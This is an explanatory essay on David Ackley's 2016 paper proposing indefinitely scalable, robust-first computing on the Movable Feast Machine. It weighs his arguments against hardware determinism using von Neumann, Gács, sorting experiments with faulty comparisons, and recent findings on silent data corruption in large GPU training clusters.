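# David Ackley's AAAI 2016 paper "Indefinite Scalability for Living Computation"

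## The paper, its author and the ideas it starts from

*Indefinite Scalability for Living Computation* (2016) is a short paper by David Ackley, a computer scientist at the University of New Mexico, about how to build computers that can grow without limit. Nearly all computers depend on a guarantee that software will not have to deal with hardware errors. Ackley proposes dropping that guarantee and building machines from many small, interchangeable computers, some of which will always be broken. They would run programs designed to handle faults and repair the damage as they run.

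Ackley wrote the paper as background for a talk at AAAI-16, the 2016 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, held in Phoenix, Arizona, from 12 to 17 February. It is written as questions from an imaginary listener and Ackley's answers. When the listener asks whether all this is "just wishes and fantasy", Ackley replies, "Well, not entirely."

The talk was part of the conference's Blue Sky Ideas track, sponsored by the Computing Community Consortium, which encourages long-range research in computing. Wright (2016), in *Blue Sky Ideas Track Held at AAAI-16*, writes that the track aimed to present ideas that could move researchers towards new problems, applications or methods. According to the Consortium's *Blue Sky Frequently Asked Questions*, papers should be open-ended and possibly "outrageous" or "wacky", and authors should not submit work they could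 send to an ordinary conference within the year. AAAI ran the track as part of its programme for senior members. AAAI's call for 2010 reserved that programme for people at least ten years past their doctorate and asked them for a "big picture" talk.

The paper won one of the Blue Sky track's three prizes, but it did not go through the same competition as the rest of the conference. AAAI (2016) counted a record 2,132 submissions to the technical programme and printed the Blue Sky papers in a separate section. Ackley offers a definition, an argument and a few illustrations, mostly from simulation, but reports no controlled comparison between his machine and a conventional one. He says that it is "still the earliest days".

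The 2016 paper condenses six earlier publications, which give fuller accounts. *Pursue Robust Indefinite Scalability* (Ackley and Cannon, 2011) presented the idea to operating-systems researchers. *A Movable Architecture for Robust Spatial Computing* (Ackley, Cannon and Williams, 2013) introduced the proposed machine at length. Ackley also published two essays alone that year, one on the conflict between efficiency and robustness and the other on custom-made "physics" for artificial organisms. *Indefinitely Scalable Computing = Artificial Life Engineering* (Ackley and Small, 2014) addressed the artificial life community, and *Artificial Life Programming in the Robust-First Attractor* (Ackley and Ackley, 2015) introduced a programming language called ulam. A Google Faculty Research Award and a grant from Van Dyke Software paid for part of the work.

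### What Ackley had worked on before

Ackley's first well-known publication is about neural networks. Ackley, Hinton and Sejnowski (1985), in *A Learning Algorithm for Boltzmann Machines*, described a network of simple units, each of them either on or off, with adjustable weights on the links between them. A unit in this network comes on with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\Delta E / T}}$$

Here $\Delta E$ measures how strongly the input from the unit's neighbours favours its being on, and $T$ acts like a temperature. When $T$ is high the choice is close to a coin toss, and when $T$ is low the unit nearly always takes the state that the input favours. With this noise, the network can get out of a mediocre arrangement and find a better one. The learning rule is also local. Each weight changes according to the behaviour of only the two units it connects, yet together the changes improve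 a measure of the whole network's performance.

Ackley is listed first on the 1985 paper, but on his homepage he credits the key ideas to Geoffrey Hinton and Terrence Sejnowski. He says he contributed simulator programming, data gathering and writing, and suggested the word "bias" for the negative of a unit's threshold. The machine in his 2016 paper also uses randomness and local interaction, although he does not cite the 1985 paper there.

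Ackley then turned to artificial life, the study of lifelike processes in software and other made things. In 1991, he and Michael Littman simulated creatures that inherited internal signals of good and bad, shaped by evolution, and learned from them while they lived. Combining evolution with learning worked well in the long run, but it also produced what Ackley calls "perversities", including cannibalism and prey that loved their predators.

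His work on computer security is more directly relevant to the 2016 proposal. He and Stephanie Forrest borrowed from biology the idea that a varied population is harder to wipe out. In 1997 they and Anil Somayaji proposed making copies of a program differ at random, so that knowing one copy would help an attacker less against another. In 2003 Ackley and other colleagues extended the idea to the instruction codes that a processor executes. By Ackley's account this was at first "a difficult sell", because every such change slightly reduced efficiency in areas where efficiency was the top priority. Engineered diversity later became common. For example, operating systems now routinely randomize where programs are placed in memory.

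That history is a partial precedent, since computing did give up some speed for robustness. But the loss of speed was small, and programmers could still assume that the hardware was perfect. Ackley has asked for a far larger concession since about 2009, when, by his account, he began work on "a computer of unlimited size".

### The conventional computer and its guarantee

A conventional computer has a processor (the CPU), which carries out instructions one after another, and a memory (the RAM), which holds both the instructions and the data. To add up a shopping bill, the processor fetches an instruction, fetches the first price, adds it to a running total and goes on to the next price. Each step uses the result of the previous step without checking it.

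Suppose the running total is 5, which an eight-bit memory cell holds as 00000101, and an electrical disturbance flips the second bit from the left. The cell now holds 01000101, which is 69. An ordinary program cannot detect the change, so it adds the next price to 69, and every later total is wrong by 64.

Hardware engineers put great effort into preventing this. They aim for a guarantee that Ackley calls hardware determinism. Under this guarantee, the hardware follows the rules of logic flawlessly for as long as the program runs, and if it cannot, the whole machine crashes at once. The shopper either gets the right total or sees the machine crash, but never gets a bill that is 64 too high.

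In a plain-language summary he supplied for Wright (2016), in *Great Innovative Idea*, Ackley defines determinism more loosely, as the certainty that running a program twice on the same inputs gives the same outputs. A chip with a permanent defect that always makes 3 + 4 come to 8 meets this definition but not the stricter one, because its results are repeatable but wrong. Ackley's case against determinism concerns the stricter guarantee of flawless logic, which implies repeatability. A program can still use chance under either definition. A card game on deterministic hardware can shuffle differently every evening because it starts each evening from a different random number.

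The guarantee requires extra hardware even when it holds. In lecture slides, Ackley (2011) pointed out that a digital machine needs dozens of amplifiers for an operation as simple as adding 1 to a number, while an analog machine can do complex mathematics with two. The digital machine uses an amplifier on every bit to remove noise. He called the resulting division of labour, in which hardware must be reliable and software must be efficient, a "Faustian Bargain". By 2016 he was complaining that academics and engineers took the bargain so much for granted that they rarely mentioned it.

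### Cellular automata

Ackley's alternative is based on a different model of computing, the cellular automaton. This is a grid of identical cells, each in one of a few states. A cell's next state depends only on its near neighbours. John von Neumann devised the first cellular automaton, on a suggestion from his colleague Stanislaw Ulam, while looking for a system that could make exact copies of itself.

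The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cellular Automata* gives a classroom example. Students sit in a row, and each of them wears a hat to the next class if exactly one of the two students beside her is wearing one now. (If neither is, hats are out of fashion, and if both are, hats are too popular.) With seven students, and one hat in the middle at the start, four classes go like this, where H marks a hat:

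```
Class 1:   .  .  .  H  .  .  .
Class 2:   .  .  H  .  H  .  .
Class 3:   .  H  .  .  .  H  .
Class 4:   H  .  H  .  H  .  H
```

Nobody planned the pattern, and each student can see at most two others. With suitable rules, such grids can compute anything a conventional computer can.

The textbook version still makes two assumptions that Ackley wants to remove. All the students change at the same moment, and none of them ever misreads the rule. Under the hat rule, if one student wears a hat by mistake, the error spreads along the row just as the first hat did, and nothing in the rule corrects it. Ackley therefore classes ordinary cellular automata with conventional computers, as designs that can grow only to a limited size. He is more hopeful about probabilistic cellular automata, whose cells follow their rules only with some likelihood. He proposes a related machine, a grid spread over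 many hardware tiles with no central clock.

### The proposal and its three concepts

Ackley proposes that computing give up deterministic execution in both hardware and software, and use the freedom to build machines of any size. He imagines one that stretches "from here to the horizon", so big that parts of it are always failing and people are using it long before it is finished. Programs on such a machine would have to be what he calls living computation. They would heal after damage, make spare copies of themselves, move about, and spread into new hardware as it arrives. Running a large computation would then be more like farming than solving a logic puzzle. In the summary for Wright, he describes reproduction, growth and healing as engineering tools, not models of any particular creature.

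Three overlapping concepts support the proposal. The one for hardware and architecture is indefinite scalability, a rule that accepts a computer design only if the computer's owners could expand it to any size without fundamental re-engineering. A lack of money, land, power or cooling may stop them from expanding it, but the design itself must not. Addresses with a fixed number of digits would break this rule, as would a central clock, because its signal can travel no faster than light.

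Ackley applies the rule strictly. The internet, as people ordinarily use it, fails because even the newer address system, IPv6, has a finite supply of addresses, though there are more than 10<sup>38</sup>. He rejects the objection that nobody will ever need so many, because allowing limits that are large enough in practice would blur the principle. He adds that a built-in limit seems, "anecdotally", to do harm long before anyone reaches it. If every machine needs a unique name from a finite pool, somebody has to issue the names and look them up, and others can forge them. Ackley grants that indefinite scalability does not solve these problems by itself, but it forces designers to face them.

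Robust-first computing is the concept for software and programming. The programmer's first duty is to make software survive faults, and speed comes after that. In 2013, Ackley and colleagues called for robustness to "climb the computational stack" from the hardware towards its users. In practice this means deliberate redundancy. A robust-first version of the shopping bill might add the prices from top to bottom, add them again from bottom to top, and start over if the totals disagreed. This would double the work but almost certainly catch the 69.

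Best-effort computing concerns the whole system, and in particular how far each layer can rely on the others. Manufacturers make the hardware as accurate as they reasonably can, but they guarantee nothing. The software can use far more computing power and in return has to help keep the computation correct, for instance by checking its results when there is time to spare.

Someone could accept one of these concepts without the others. A programmer can write robust-first software for an ordinary laptop, and a carmaker may want a computer that degrades gradually under stress without wanting one that can grow indefinitely. Ackley connects the concepts by arguing that every unit of hardware has some small chance of an undetected error, so a large enough machine, running for long enough, will pass errors on to its software. If that is right, big machines need software that can cope with errors,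 but it doesn't follow that they need tiles, cellular automata or programs that reproduce.

### What the paper is aimed at

Ackley objects to what he calls "CPU and RAM computing" as the architecture for large systems. He argues that processor clock speeds have stopped rising, that keeping the working memories of many processor cores consistent takes more and more resources, and that deterministic machines are predictable to attackers. Each tile of his own machine is still a small conventional computer with a processor and memory, and he says that ordinary electronics manufacturing would be enough to make it.

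The paper does not mention graphics processors, the chips on which most large AI models run, or neural networks or machine learning, despite its audience and Ackley's own past. He discusses AI only in one answer near the end, where he contrasts traditional computing with robust-first computing and argues that the dominance of deterministic hardware has favored one of two rival styles of AI research. He means deterministic hardware in general and does not discuss chips or programs specific to AI, so any bearing on AI hardware has to be inferred. His claim about size is easy to apply to a hall full of graphics processors, because it depends on how much hardware is running and for how long, whatever the chips are computing. It is harder to draw conclusions about AI software. Ackley writes that typical programs ignore the possibility of hardware errors altogether, but he gives no evidence on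 whether that holds for the programs that train neural networks, or on how much an undetected error would harm them.

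## Why Ackley says error-free hardware cannot keep growing

Ackley's main argument against hardware determinism is that a large enough machine, running for long enough, will pass undetected errors on to its software. Ackley makes the argument in words, but it is easy to put into symbols. Suppose a machine has $N$ units and runs for $T$ hours, and each unit has a probability $p$ of an undetected error in any given hour. The expected number of undetected errors is then $NTp$. If errors strike independently, the chance of at least one is

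$$P = 1 - (1-p)^{NT} \approx 1 - e^{-NTp}$$

If $p = 10^{-9}$ (one in a billion) and 100,000 units run for 10,000 hours (about 14 months), then $NTp$ is 1. The owners should expect one undetected error, and the chance of at least one is 63%. With ten times as many units, they should expect ten, and the chance of having none drops to about 1 in 22,000.

Ackley concedes that engineers can make errors unlikely for any machine size they know in advance. To hold the million-unit machine to a 1% chance of error, they would need units with $p = 10^{-12}$, a thousand times better than before. His objection is that the chance of error rises again as the owners keep adding the same units.

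Ackley's argument proves that no fixed design can keep its guarantee at every size, but not that engineers will run out of better designs. They could improve the units every time the machine grows, and if $p$ falls as fast as $NT$ rises, the risk stays the same. Ackley can answer this objection only by appealing to his rule of indefinite scalability, under which a new and better unit for each generation counts as re-engineering.

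Engineers could also catch errors by having two units perform every step and repeating any step on which they disagree. This requires twice the hardware, but if the units' errors are independent, the probability that both go wrong in the same hour is only $p^2$, or $10^{-18}$ in the example. Two units with the same design flaw would not have independent errors, and could agree on a wrong answer. If software does the comparing, it no longer assumes that the hardware is perfect, which is part of what Ackley wants.

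### Von Neumann on the price of reliability

Ackley appeals to John von Neumann for support. In his 1948 lecture *General and Logical Theory of Automata*, von Neumann warned that small chances of failure accumulate over a long chain of operations until the result is worthless. He estimated that a fast machine might need 10<sup>12</sup> operations for a typical problem. He therefore expected a new logic of automata that would account for the length of the chain and allow every operation to fail with a low but non-zero probability. *Von Neumann's critique of automata theory and logic in computer science* (2019) reproduces this passage.

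The 2016 paper presents von Neumann's passage as a prediction that something else would "soon" supplant hardware determinism. That is stronger than the passage itself, which discusses mathematical theory and sets no date. Hardware determinism survived, which Ackley blames on design lock-in and network effects. A commenter in a LessWrong discussion of the passage, *Von Neumann's critique of automata theory and logic in computer science*, gives a simpler explanation, that engineers improved the hardware until the noise became negligible.

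In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, von Neumann (1952) also worked out how much extra hardware a reliable machine would need if its parts stayed unreliable. He considered parts that fail once in every 200 operations, and replaced each wire with a bundle of wires carrying the same signal. The bundle means yes if at least 93% of its wires are on, and no if at most 7% are. After each operation, extra parts push the bundle back towards all on or all off, whichever is nearer.

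He calculated that a machine of 2,500 vacuum tubes would need about 14,000 wires in each bundle to run eight hours between errors. He called this impractical with the technology of the day. Once the bundles were that large, though, further reliability would take relatively little extra hardware, since enlarging them by another 25% would make the machine 1,600 times more reliable.

This result weakens Ackley's argument. Gács (1986), in *Reliable Computation with Cellular Automata*, puts the number of unreliable parts needed to replace $n$ perfect ones at around $n \log n$. Going from a million parts to a billion raises the logarithm by only half, so a fixed error rate is no barrier to very large and almost certainly correct computations, provided that the parts are good enough to start with. (In von Neumann's scheme, no bundle is big enough once parts fail more than about 1.07% of the time.)

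Gács had a different objection to von Neumann's circuits. Their wiring is too intricate to lay out in three-dimensional space with wires of constant length, and longer wires fail more often. He proved that a row of simple cells, each communicating only with its neighbours, can avoid this problem. The cells continually repair their own organisation and can carry out arbitrarily large computations reliably, even though every cell has a constant chance of error at every step. The redundancy still has to grow slowly with the size of the computation, and the proof covers only temporary faults, not cells that break permanently. Gács's theorem is better support for local, self-repairing machines than anything Ackley cites in 2016. It also suggests that such machines need not be limited to approximate answers.

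### Sorting cards with a faulty comparison

Ackley argues separately that programmers, in pursuit of efficiency, strip out the redundancy that would let software survive an error. In *Beyond efficiency* (2013), he called the result "CEO" software, for "Correctness and Efficiency Only", and used a deck of cards to show its danger.

Ackley gave shuffled decks of 52 cards to three standard sorting methods. Bubble sort goes through the deck repeatedly, swapping neighbouring cards that are in the wrong order. Merge sort puts small groups in order and combines them into larger ones. Quick sort picks a card, puts lower cards on one side of it and higher cards on the other, and then does the same within each side. Ackley says bubble sort would take years to sort a billion items, while quick sort took less than ten minutes on his laptop.

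He then made the part of the program that compares two cards give a random answer 10% of the time. He scored each result by adding up every card's distance from its proper place, which gives 0 for a perfect deck and 1,352 for a reversed one. He averaged the scores over 1,000 decks. In a harder version, the comparison also repeated its previous answer half the time. Ackley showed the averages for the easier version only as a bar chart, but Beechly's *tensort* (2024), a software package inspired by the essay, gives figures from a rerun.

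| Method | 10% random answers (Beechly) | Sticky answers as well (Ackley) |
|---|---|---|
| Bubble sort | 4 | nearly 90 |
| Quick sort | 202 | above 550 |
| Merge sort | 201 | above 650 |

An unsorted deck scores about 900 on average, so merge sort removed less than a third of the disorder under the sticky fault. Bubble sort does better because it compares the same cards many times, and a later comparison often undoes an earlier mistake. A wrong answer also moves a card by only one place. In quick sort, one wrong answer can send a card to the wrong half of the deck, and no later step brings it back.

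Ackley admits that quick sort and merge sort become competitive with bubble sort if they make each comparison six times and take the most common answer. He calls this a "cheap hack", but it is a serious qualification to his argument. By a rough count, merge sort needs about 250 comparisons for 52 cards and bubble sort needs 1,300 or more, so repeating each comparison six times brings merge sort to about the same amount of work as bubble sort. When faults are independent, the amount of checking seems to matter more than the choice of method. The sticky fault is better evidence for Ackley, because a stuck comparison tends to give the same wrong answer however often it is repeated. With that fault, the six-times versions of both fast methods still scored above 250.

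Other tests show a less simple trade-off between efficiency and robustness. In *Robustness versus Performance in Sorting and Tournament Algorithms*, Elmenreich, Ibounig and Fehérvári (2009) tested a different fault, in which random noise made mistakes more likely when comparing items of similar value. Bubble sort was again more accurate than merge sort and quick sort, but they judged merge sort the best compromise between accuracy and effort. Insertion sort was both slow and inaccurate, so inefficiency alone doesn't make a method robust. Beechly designed new methods that scored 51 and 11 on Ackley's easier test and, on average, scale to long lists about as well as the fast methods do.

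In Ackley's experiment, only the comparison fails. The memory that holds the cards and the code that moves them work perfectly, though on a faulty computer they could fail too. The experiment therefore shows that a correct and efficient program can respond very badly to a small fault, but not that bubble sort would survive on bad hardware.

### The claim about security

Ackley argues that determinism harms security by making machines predictable and by encouraging programmers to write efficient and therefore fragile software. In the 2013 essay he adds that a single fault in highly efficient software could corrupt a machine's behaviour indefinitely. Random faults seldom do this, he says, but attackers do it on purpose. He expects robust software to help as sanitation helps public health, by making infections rarer and milder without curing any particular disease.

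The 2016 paper supports this claim only with the analogy, not with an experiment. The mechanism is plausible, and Ackley's earlier work on making copies of a program differ is an example of unpredictability hindering attackers. But that work ran on ordinary deterministic hardware. An attacker also chooses which faults to cause. If someone rigs the card comparison to give the opposite answer every time, bubble sort will put the deck in reverse order. A system that tolerates accidental faults may therefore not tolerate deliberate ones, and Ackley doesn't test whether it does.

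### Silent errors in AI training

In 2016 Ackley offered little evidence that undetected errors mattered in practice. He cited *Toward Exascale Resilience* (2009), by Cappello and colleagues, on supercomputers that would perform 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second, and said the concern was already more than theoretical in supercomputing. Training large AI models has since become a much better test. Thousands of graphics processors (GPUs) work on one model for weeks and keep exchanging results, so an error on one can spread to all the others. Engineers use the term silent data corruption (SDC) for a wrong result that raises no error signal.

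*SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collects figures from three companies. Meta had a hardware failure about every 2.78 hours while training on 16,000 GPUs, and attributed roughly 1.4% of the failures to SDC. Google sees an SDC event every week or two in its clusters of AI chips. ByteDance recorded 6,096 "implicit errors" in three months, which may include errors other than SDC.

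Meta's figures give a rough value for $p$. Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) note in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* that Meta attributed six interruptions in 54 days to SDC. In that time, 16,000 GPUs run for about 21 million GPU-hours, so the rate is about $3 \times 10^{-7}$ per GPU-hour. This is about 300 times the rate in the worked example above, and it includes only the errors that somebody noticed and traced. Ackley was right on this point, even for systems of a size that companies have already reached.

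Most of ByteDance's incidents came from a few defective GPUs that corrupted results repeatedly, so the formula is wrong to give every unit the same small risk. Meta wrote in 2025 that silent corruption affects about one device in a thousand. Errors concentrated in a few devices are easier for engineers to deal with than evenly spread ones, because they can remove the defective GPUs.

Finding the bad GPU is hard. Zheng and colleagues studied 23 defective GPUs from ByteDance's clusters and found that standard tests miss more than 60% of such devices. Some fail only on particular calculations with particular data. When engineers reran the work that had first exposed the problem, one GPU might fail every time and another once in 100 million attempts. Error-correcting memory and temperature sensors gave no warning. Testing new hardware isn't enough, because only a quarter of the faults appeared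 before deployment and 40% appeared after about a year of use.

To measure how much harm the errors do, Ma and colleagues obtained 15 faulty machines from a cloud provider and trained identical models on each of them and on a healthy partner. At each training step, the software computes a gradient and uses it to adjust the model's weights. The faults never distorted the gradient by more than 5.1% of its size. In models trained from scratch, the loss (the usual measure of a model's error) looked the same on faulty and healthy machines, although the weights grew increasingly different.

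They also fine-tuned an existing model, and most of the faulty machines produced models about as good as the healthy machine's. But on one faulty machine the loss jumped near the end of the run, and the resulting model scored zero on a reading test, compared with 91% for the healthy machine's model.

Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, deliberately flipped bits during matrix multiplications on a single GPU. Many flips did no visible harm. The damaging ones hit the exponent, the part of a stored number that sets its scale, and the worst produced invalid values or a lasting rise in the loss. In a model with 1.3 billion parameters, repeated faults raised the final loss from 3.26 to 3.34. When the software checked for suspicious updates and redid those steps, the final loss returned to 3.26, and the checks added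 about 1% to the running time. The injected faults were far more frequent than real ones, and the researchers switched them off while the software redid a step.

Training naturally tolerates some errors, but nobcan rely on that. Meta goes further, calling this tolerance inadequate in most realistic cases, though it publishes no measurements to support the claim. The results of Ma and colleagues, from fairly short runs on single machines, suggest frequent small effects and occasional disastrous ones.

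ByteDance responded by making its training more deterministic, which is the evidence that fits Ackley's argument least well. Normally, even healthy GPUs don't give exactly repeatable results. Computers round numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the total slightly, and the order can vary from run to run. In one case, engineers restarted training ten times from the same saved state. The loss spiked in six of the runs, at varying points, and at first nobody could tell whether software or hardware caused the spikes.

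ByteDance now fixes the order of calculations and messages so that healthy GPUs given the same data produce identical bits. This changes the time per training step by less than 0.01%. When something looks wrong, SDCHunter splits the cluster in half, gives both halves the same data and compares compact fingerprints of their results. It then replays the suspicious part in more detail until it finds the faulty GPU. Zheng and colleagues report that the system has handled 40 incidents, and that training can resume within an hour of isolating the suspect machines.

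Ackley wrote that hardware determinism is "a property of small systems". Zheng and colleagues assume that no single GPU is trustworthy, so ByteDance has not restored the guarantee he had in mind. Its software checks the hardware by comparing redundant results, much as Ackley wanted. But the check depends on exact repeatability, which he proposed to give up and which turned out to add almost no overhead.

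The method starts only when someone notices a symptom, and one of the machines that Ma and colleagues tested kept corrupting its gradients without disturbing the loss. It also needs at least one healthy copy of the computation for comparison, which becomes harder to find as errors become more frequent. At the rate implied by Meta's figures, a cluster would need about 3.5 million GPUs, more than 200 times as many as Meta used, before engineers should expect a new error during an hour's replay. That estimate leaves out errors that nobody noticed, so the real threshold is probably lower. ByteDance's success therefore doesn't refute Ackley's claim about machines of unlimited size, but it weakens his view that keeping determinism is already hurting computing.

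## The machine Ackley proposed instead

A conventional computer is deterministic, synchronous, centralized and bounded. In the abstract of a talk at the Santa Fe Institute, Ackley argued that these four simplifying assumptions interlock, which makes the design hard to change. He proposed giving up all four at once. His rule of indefinite scalability requires that owners be able to expand a machine to any size without redesigning it, which rules out most of the usual ways of connecting computers.

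### What the rule forbids

Addresses are the simplest case. In a passage quoted in High Scalability's *Pursue robust indefinite scalability with the Movable Feast Machine*, Ackley and Cannon gave the example of a sorting program for a 32-bit machine. Such a machine can address about 4.3 billion memory locations, so anyone who wants to sort more numbers than that has to re-engineer the program.

In *Robustness in computer science* (2011), Ackley replaces unique names and global coordinates with relative addresses. "Two sites to the north" works anywhere in a machine of any size, but it doesn't help find a particular computer a thousand miles away. Ackley thinks even the internet could meet the rule if it made heavy use of anycasting, which sends a request to any suitable machine instead of a named one. Machines would then be limited to a fixed set of request types.

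The speed of light, which rules out a central clock, also rules out some networks that look very scalable in theory. A hypercube, a wiring pattern from parallel computing, can connect about a million machines with 20 links each, and no message needs more than 20 hops. Each further link per machine doubles the number of machines and adds only one hop. If every hop took a nanosecond, a message could cross a hypercube of 2<sup>100</sup> machines, or about 10<sup>30</sup>, in 100 nanoseconds. But light travels only 30 metres in that time, and that many machines would fit within 30 metres only if each were less than five nanometres across. In practice, the links have to get longer, and so slower, as the network grows.

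A flat grid of tiles can keep all its links short, but messages take much longer to cross it. In a square of a million tiles, a message from one corner to the opposite one needs 1,998 hops. Ackley and Cannon listed fast global communication among the things they were giving up. Programs whose distant parts often need to exchange results will run slower without it.

The rule also forbids a global reset, or any assumption that the whole machine started at the same time. The owners will be using some tiles while still installing others, so a program can't count on finding the machine in a known state, and the owners can't restart the whole machine as a last resort.

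### One event at a time

The Movable Feast Machine (MFM) is Ackley's main example of a design that obeys these restrictions. Every tile runs an identical control program and treats its working memory as a patch of a shared grid. Each grid site holds an atom, a small pattern of bits, and the atom's type determines its behaviour. Tiles also keep copies of sites just across their borders. All computation consists of events, which go roughly like this:

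1. A tile picks one of its sites at random. The event window is the neighbourhood around that site.
2. If the event could affect sites that a neighbouring tile also has copies of, the two tiles race for a lock, so that they don't change the same sites at once.
3. The tile reads the type of the atom at the centre and runs the short function that belongs to that type. The function can read and change anything in the window, but nothing outside it.
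4. The tile brings the neighbour's copies up to date, releases the lock and picks another site.

The window is enormous by the standards of cellular automata. In the classroom example each student's hat depended on two neighbours, so a table with four rows covers every case. Ackley puts the event window at "thousands of bits", and a table for even 2,000 bits would need about 10<sup>602</sup> rows. That is why the tile runs a function instead. (For a sense of scale, a diamond reaching four steps from its centre covers 41 sites, and with 64 bits at each site it would hold 2,624 bits.)

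The function itself is deterministic, although the machine as a whole is meant to do without determinism. Ackley limits the determinism to one brief event in one window, so a single miscalculation can directly damage only a small area. A tile with a persistent fault is a worse problem because it may get event after event wrong, and the atoms around it would have to repair the damage faster than it spreads.

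The machine has no common clock, so Ackley measures time in average events per site (AEPS), the total number of events divided by the number of sites. Because events occur at randomly chosen sites, about 37% of sites will have had no event after 1 AEPS.

Programmers write the functions in ulam, a language Ackley introduced in 2015. It resembles ordinary object-oriented languages, and its compiler translates it into C++ and then into machine code. Programmers can write normal step-by-step code for each event because nothing else can change the window during the event. This protection ends when the event does, so if an atom writes a value into the site beside it, another atom may erase or move that value before the first atom's next turn.

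### The Fork Bomb

The complete ulam program in the 2016 paper has one working instruction, `ew[1] = ew[0]`, which copies the atom at the centre of the event window (`ew[0]`) to an adjacent site (`ew[1]`). The program's settings choose that site at random from the neighbours at each event. Ackley calls the element a Fork Bomb, after a type of program that swamps a computer by endlessly starting copies of itself.

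Suppose a small grid contains one Fork Bomb (F) and one passive atom of data (D). Three events might go like this:

```
Start        Event 1      Event 2      Event 3
. . . .      . . . .      F . . .      F . . .
. F D .      F F D .      F F D .      F F F .
. . . .      . . . .      . . . .      . . . .
```

In event 1 the original Fork Bomb copies itself to the left. In event 2 the new Fork Bomb copies itself upwards. In event 3 the original copies itself to the right and destroys the data. If the Fork Bomb at the top then copies itself downwards, nothing changes, because that site already holds a Fork Bomb. The trace leaves out the events at other sites, which at the start would be eleven out of every twelve.

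The population grows quickly at first. Later, most copies land on existing Fork Bombs, and only the Fork Bombs near the edge still spread into empty space. If someone clears part of the grid, the remaining ones refill it, so this one-line program has a crude ability to heal.

The Fork Bomb is also a problem for Ackley's claim that such machines would be hard to attack. It overwrites whatever it meets, and nothing in the basic event loop stops it. Useful programs would need their own defences, and the 2016 paper doesn't show any program surviving a Fork Bomb.

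### A sorter that is never quite right

In the Demon Horde Sort, emitters on the right of the grid release Data atoms, each holding a random 32-bit number. Sorter atoms carry the numbers to the left, where absorbers remove them. Small numbers should leave near the top and large ones near the bottom.

Each Sorter stores the last number it moved. Suppose that number was 40 and the Sorter now finds a 70. It moves the 70 to the left and also tries to move it down, because 70 is larger than 40. It then stores 70, so if it finds a 55 next, it tries to move the 55 up. This memory lets a Sorter compare two numbers that were never close enough to interact directly.

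The 55 went up because the Sorter had just moved a 70. If the Sorter had just moved a 40, the 55 would have gone down, so a single move is unreliable. But Sorters move each number many times on its way across, and most comparisons send a large number down. Once large numbers have collected near the bottom, the Sorters there mostly compare large numbers with each other, which should separate the very large from the fairly large. As with bubble sort in Ackley's card experiment, later comparisons can undo earlier mistakes.

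The output is still only approximately sorted. A channel 20 rows wide has at most 20 exit positions for billions of possible values, so the channel's width limits how finely the machine can separate the numbers. Making the channel longer in proportion to its width generally improves the result. Ackley adds that exact correctness isn't well defined, because the numbers come in unpredictably and the largest may not have arrived yet. That is true of his task, but an ordinary program could collect a batch of numbers and sort it exactly. The example is therefore little help in judging how the machine would handle work that needs exact results, such as payroll.

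A separate group of atoms, the Dynamic Regulator, keeps the number of Sorters at a reasonable level. Ackley's 2011 slides give the rules for a simpler version with two types of atom, DReg and Stem. At each event, a DReg looks at a random neighbouring site. If the site is empty, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the DReg creates another DReg there. If it doesn't, there is a 1 in 200 chance that it creates a Stem. If the site contains another DReg, there is a 1 in 10 chance that the first DReg erases it. For any other atom, the chance is 1 in 100. The DReg then moves at random.

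These odds are enough to work out where the population settles. Let $e$, $d$ and $s$ be the fractions of sites that are empty, hold a DReg and hold a Stem, and assume that the atoms are well mixed. Creation and erasure balance when

$$\frac{e}{1000} = \frac{d}{10} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{e}{200} \approx \frac{s}{100}$$

So $d$ is a hundredth of $e$, and $s$ is about half of $e$. Since the three fractions add up to 1, about 66% of the sites end up empty, 33% hold Stems and less than 1% hold DRegs. If a fault wipes out half the Stems, the DRegs gradually replace them, even though no atom counts the population. A DReg never erases itself, so the rules can't remove the last one. A hardware fault could, and then regulation would stop for good.

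### A data switch that rebuilds itself

The most elaborate example in the 2016 paper is a switch that routes data between four ports, in a simulation of four tiles. It starts as a single atom, which builds a box, adds a layer of insulating wall with the ports set into it, and lays out a grid of routing atoms inside. Routing atoms near a port detect it and pass the information on to other routing atoms. This "gossip" forms gradients that guide each packet of data towards its destination. A packet carries 32 bits of data and an eight-bit sequence number, but the switch does not put packets back in order.

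By 1,000 AEPS the switch had finished building itself, though it still had a backlog of data. By 2,000 it was running smoothly. At 2,500 Ackley reset three of the four tiles. The switch began to rebuild at once, and he described its state at 3,000 as "almost healed".

This recovery is impressive for a structure with no central repair plan, and a conventional program probably wouldn't survive losing three quarters of its memory. But the evidence is one illustrated run with one kind of damage. Ackley doesn't report how many packets were lost or how often the switch fails to recover. A reset is also a fairly simple kind of failure, and a tile that kept running and filled its sites with plausible but wrong atoms would be a harder test.

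It is also unclear how fast the machine would be, because the 2016 paper gives no event rate for the switch, which Ackley himself calls a "toy". The switch would take one second to build at 1,000 events per site per second, but almost 17 minutes at one event per site per second. In his 2011 slides, Ackley had suggested the event rate as a standard measure, along with computing power per milligram of tile, because total speed means little for a machine of no fixed size. Without an event rate, nobody can use the switch to compare his machine's speed or cost with an ordinary computer's.

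### Objections at the 2011 workshop

Operating-systems researchers had raised some of these problems five years earlier, when Ackley presented the machine at the HotOS workshop. In their summary of the discussion in *Conference Reports*, Akoush, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2011) include one criticism that the hardware would cost too much for the computing it delivered, and they record no answer to it. Ackley later stated that conventional factories could make the tiles, which shows that the machine is feasible but does not show that it is worth the money.

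Michael Walfish of the University of Texas at Austin asked what kinds of computation the machine could represent. Ackley replied that it could represent any "stochastic flow-sorting" computation, a category that includes the Demon Horde Sort but sounds very narrow for a proposed successor to the general-purpose computer. His own work suggests a wider range. The 2011 slides describe atoms that read a chain of other atoms as a program and execute it, and High Scalability links to a video of a NAND gate in the machine. Engineers can build any logic circuit from NAND gates, but it is much less certain that they could build a large one in the MFM and keep it working at a tolerable speed.

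Toby Murray, of the Australian research centre NICTA and the University of New South Wales, asked how to quantify the error in the machine's output. Ackley acknowledged this was hard and said replication and repetition could reduce the error. This is reasonable engineering advice, but a user still needs some idea of how wrong an answer may be. Von Neumann and Gács could calculate or bound the errors in their designs, but Ackley has offered no similar calculation or bound for his.

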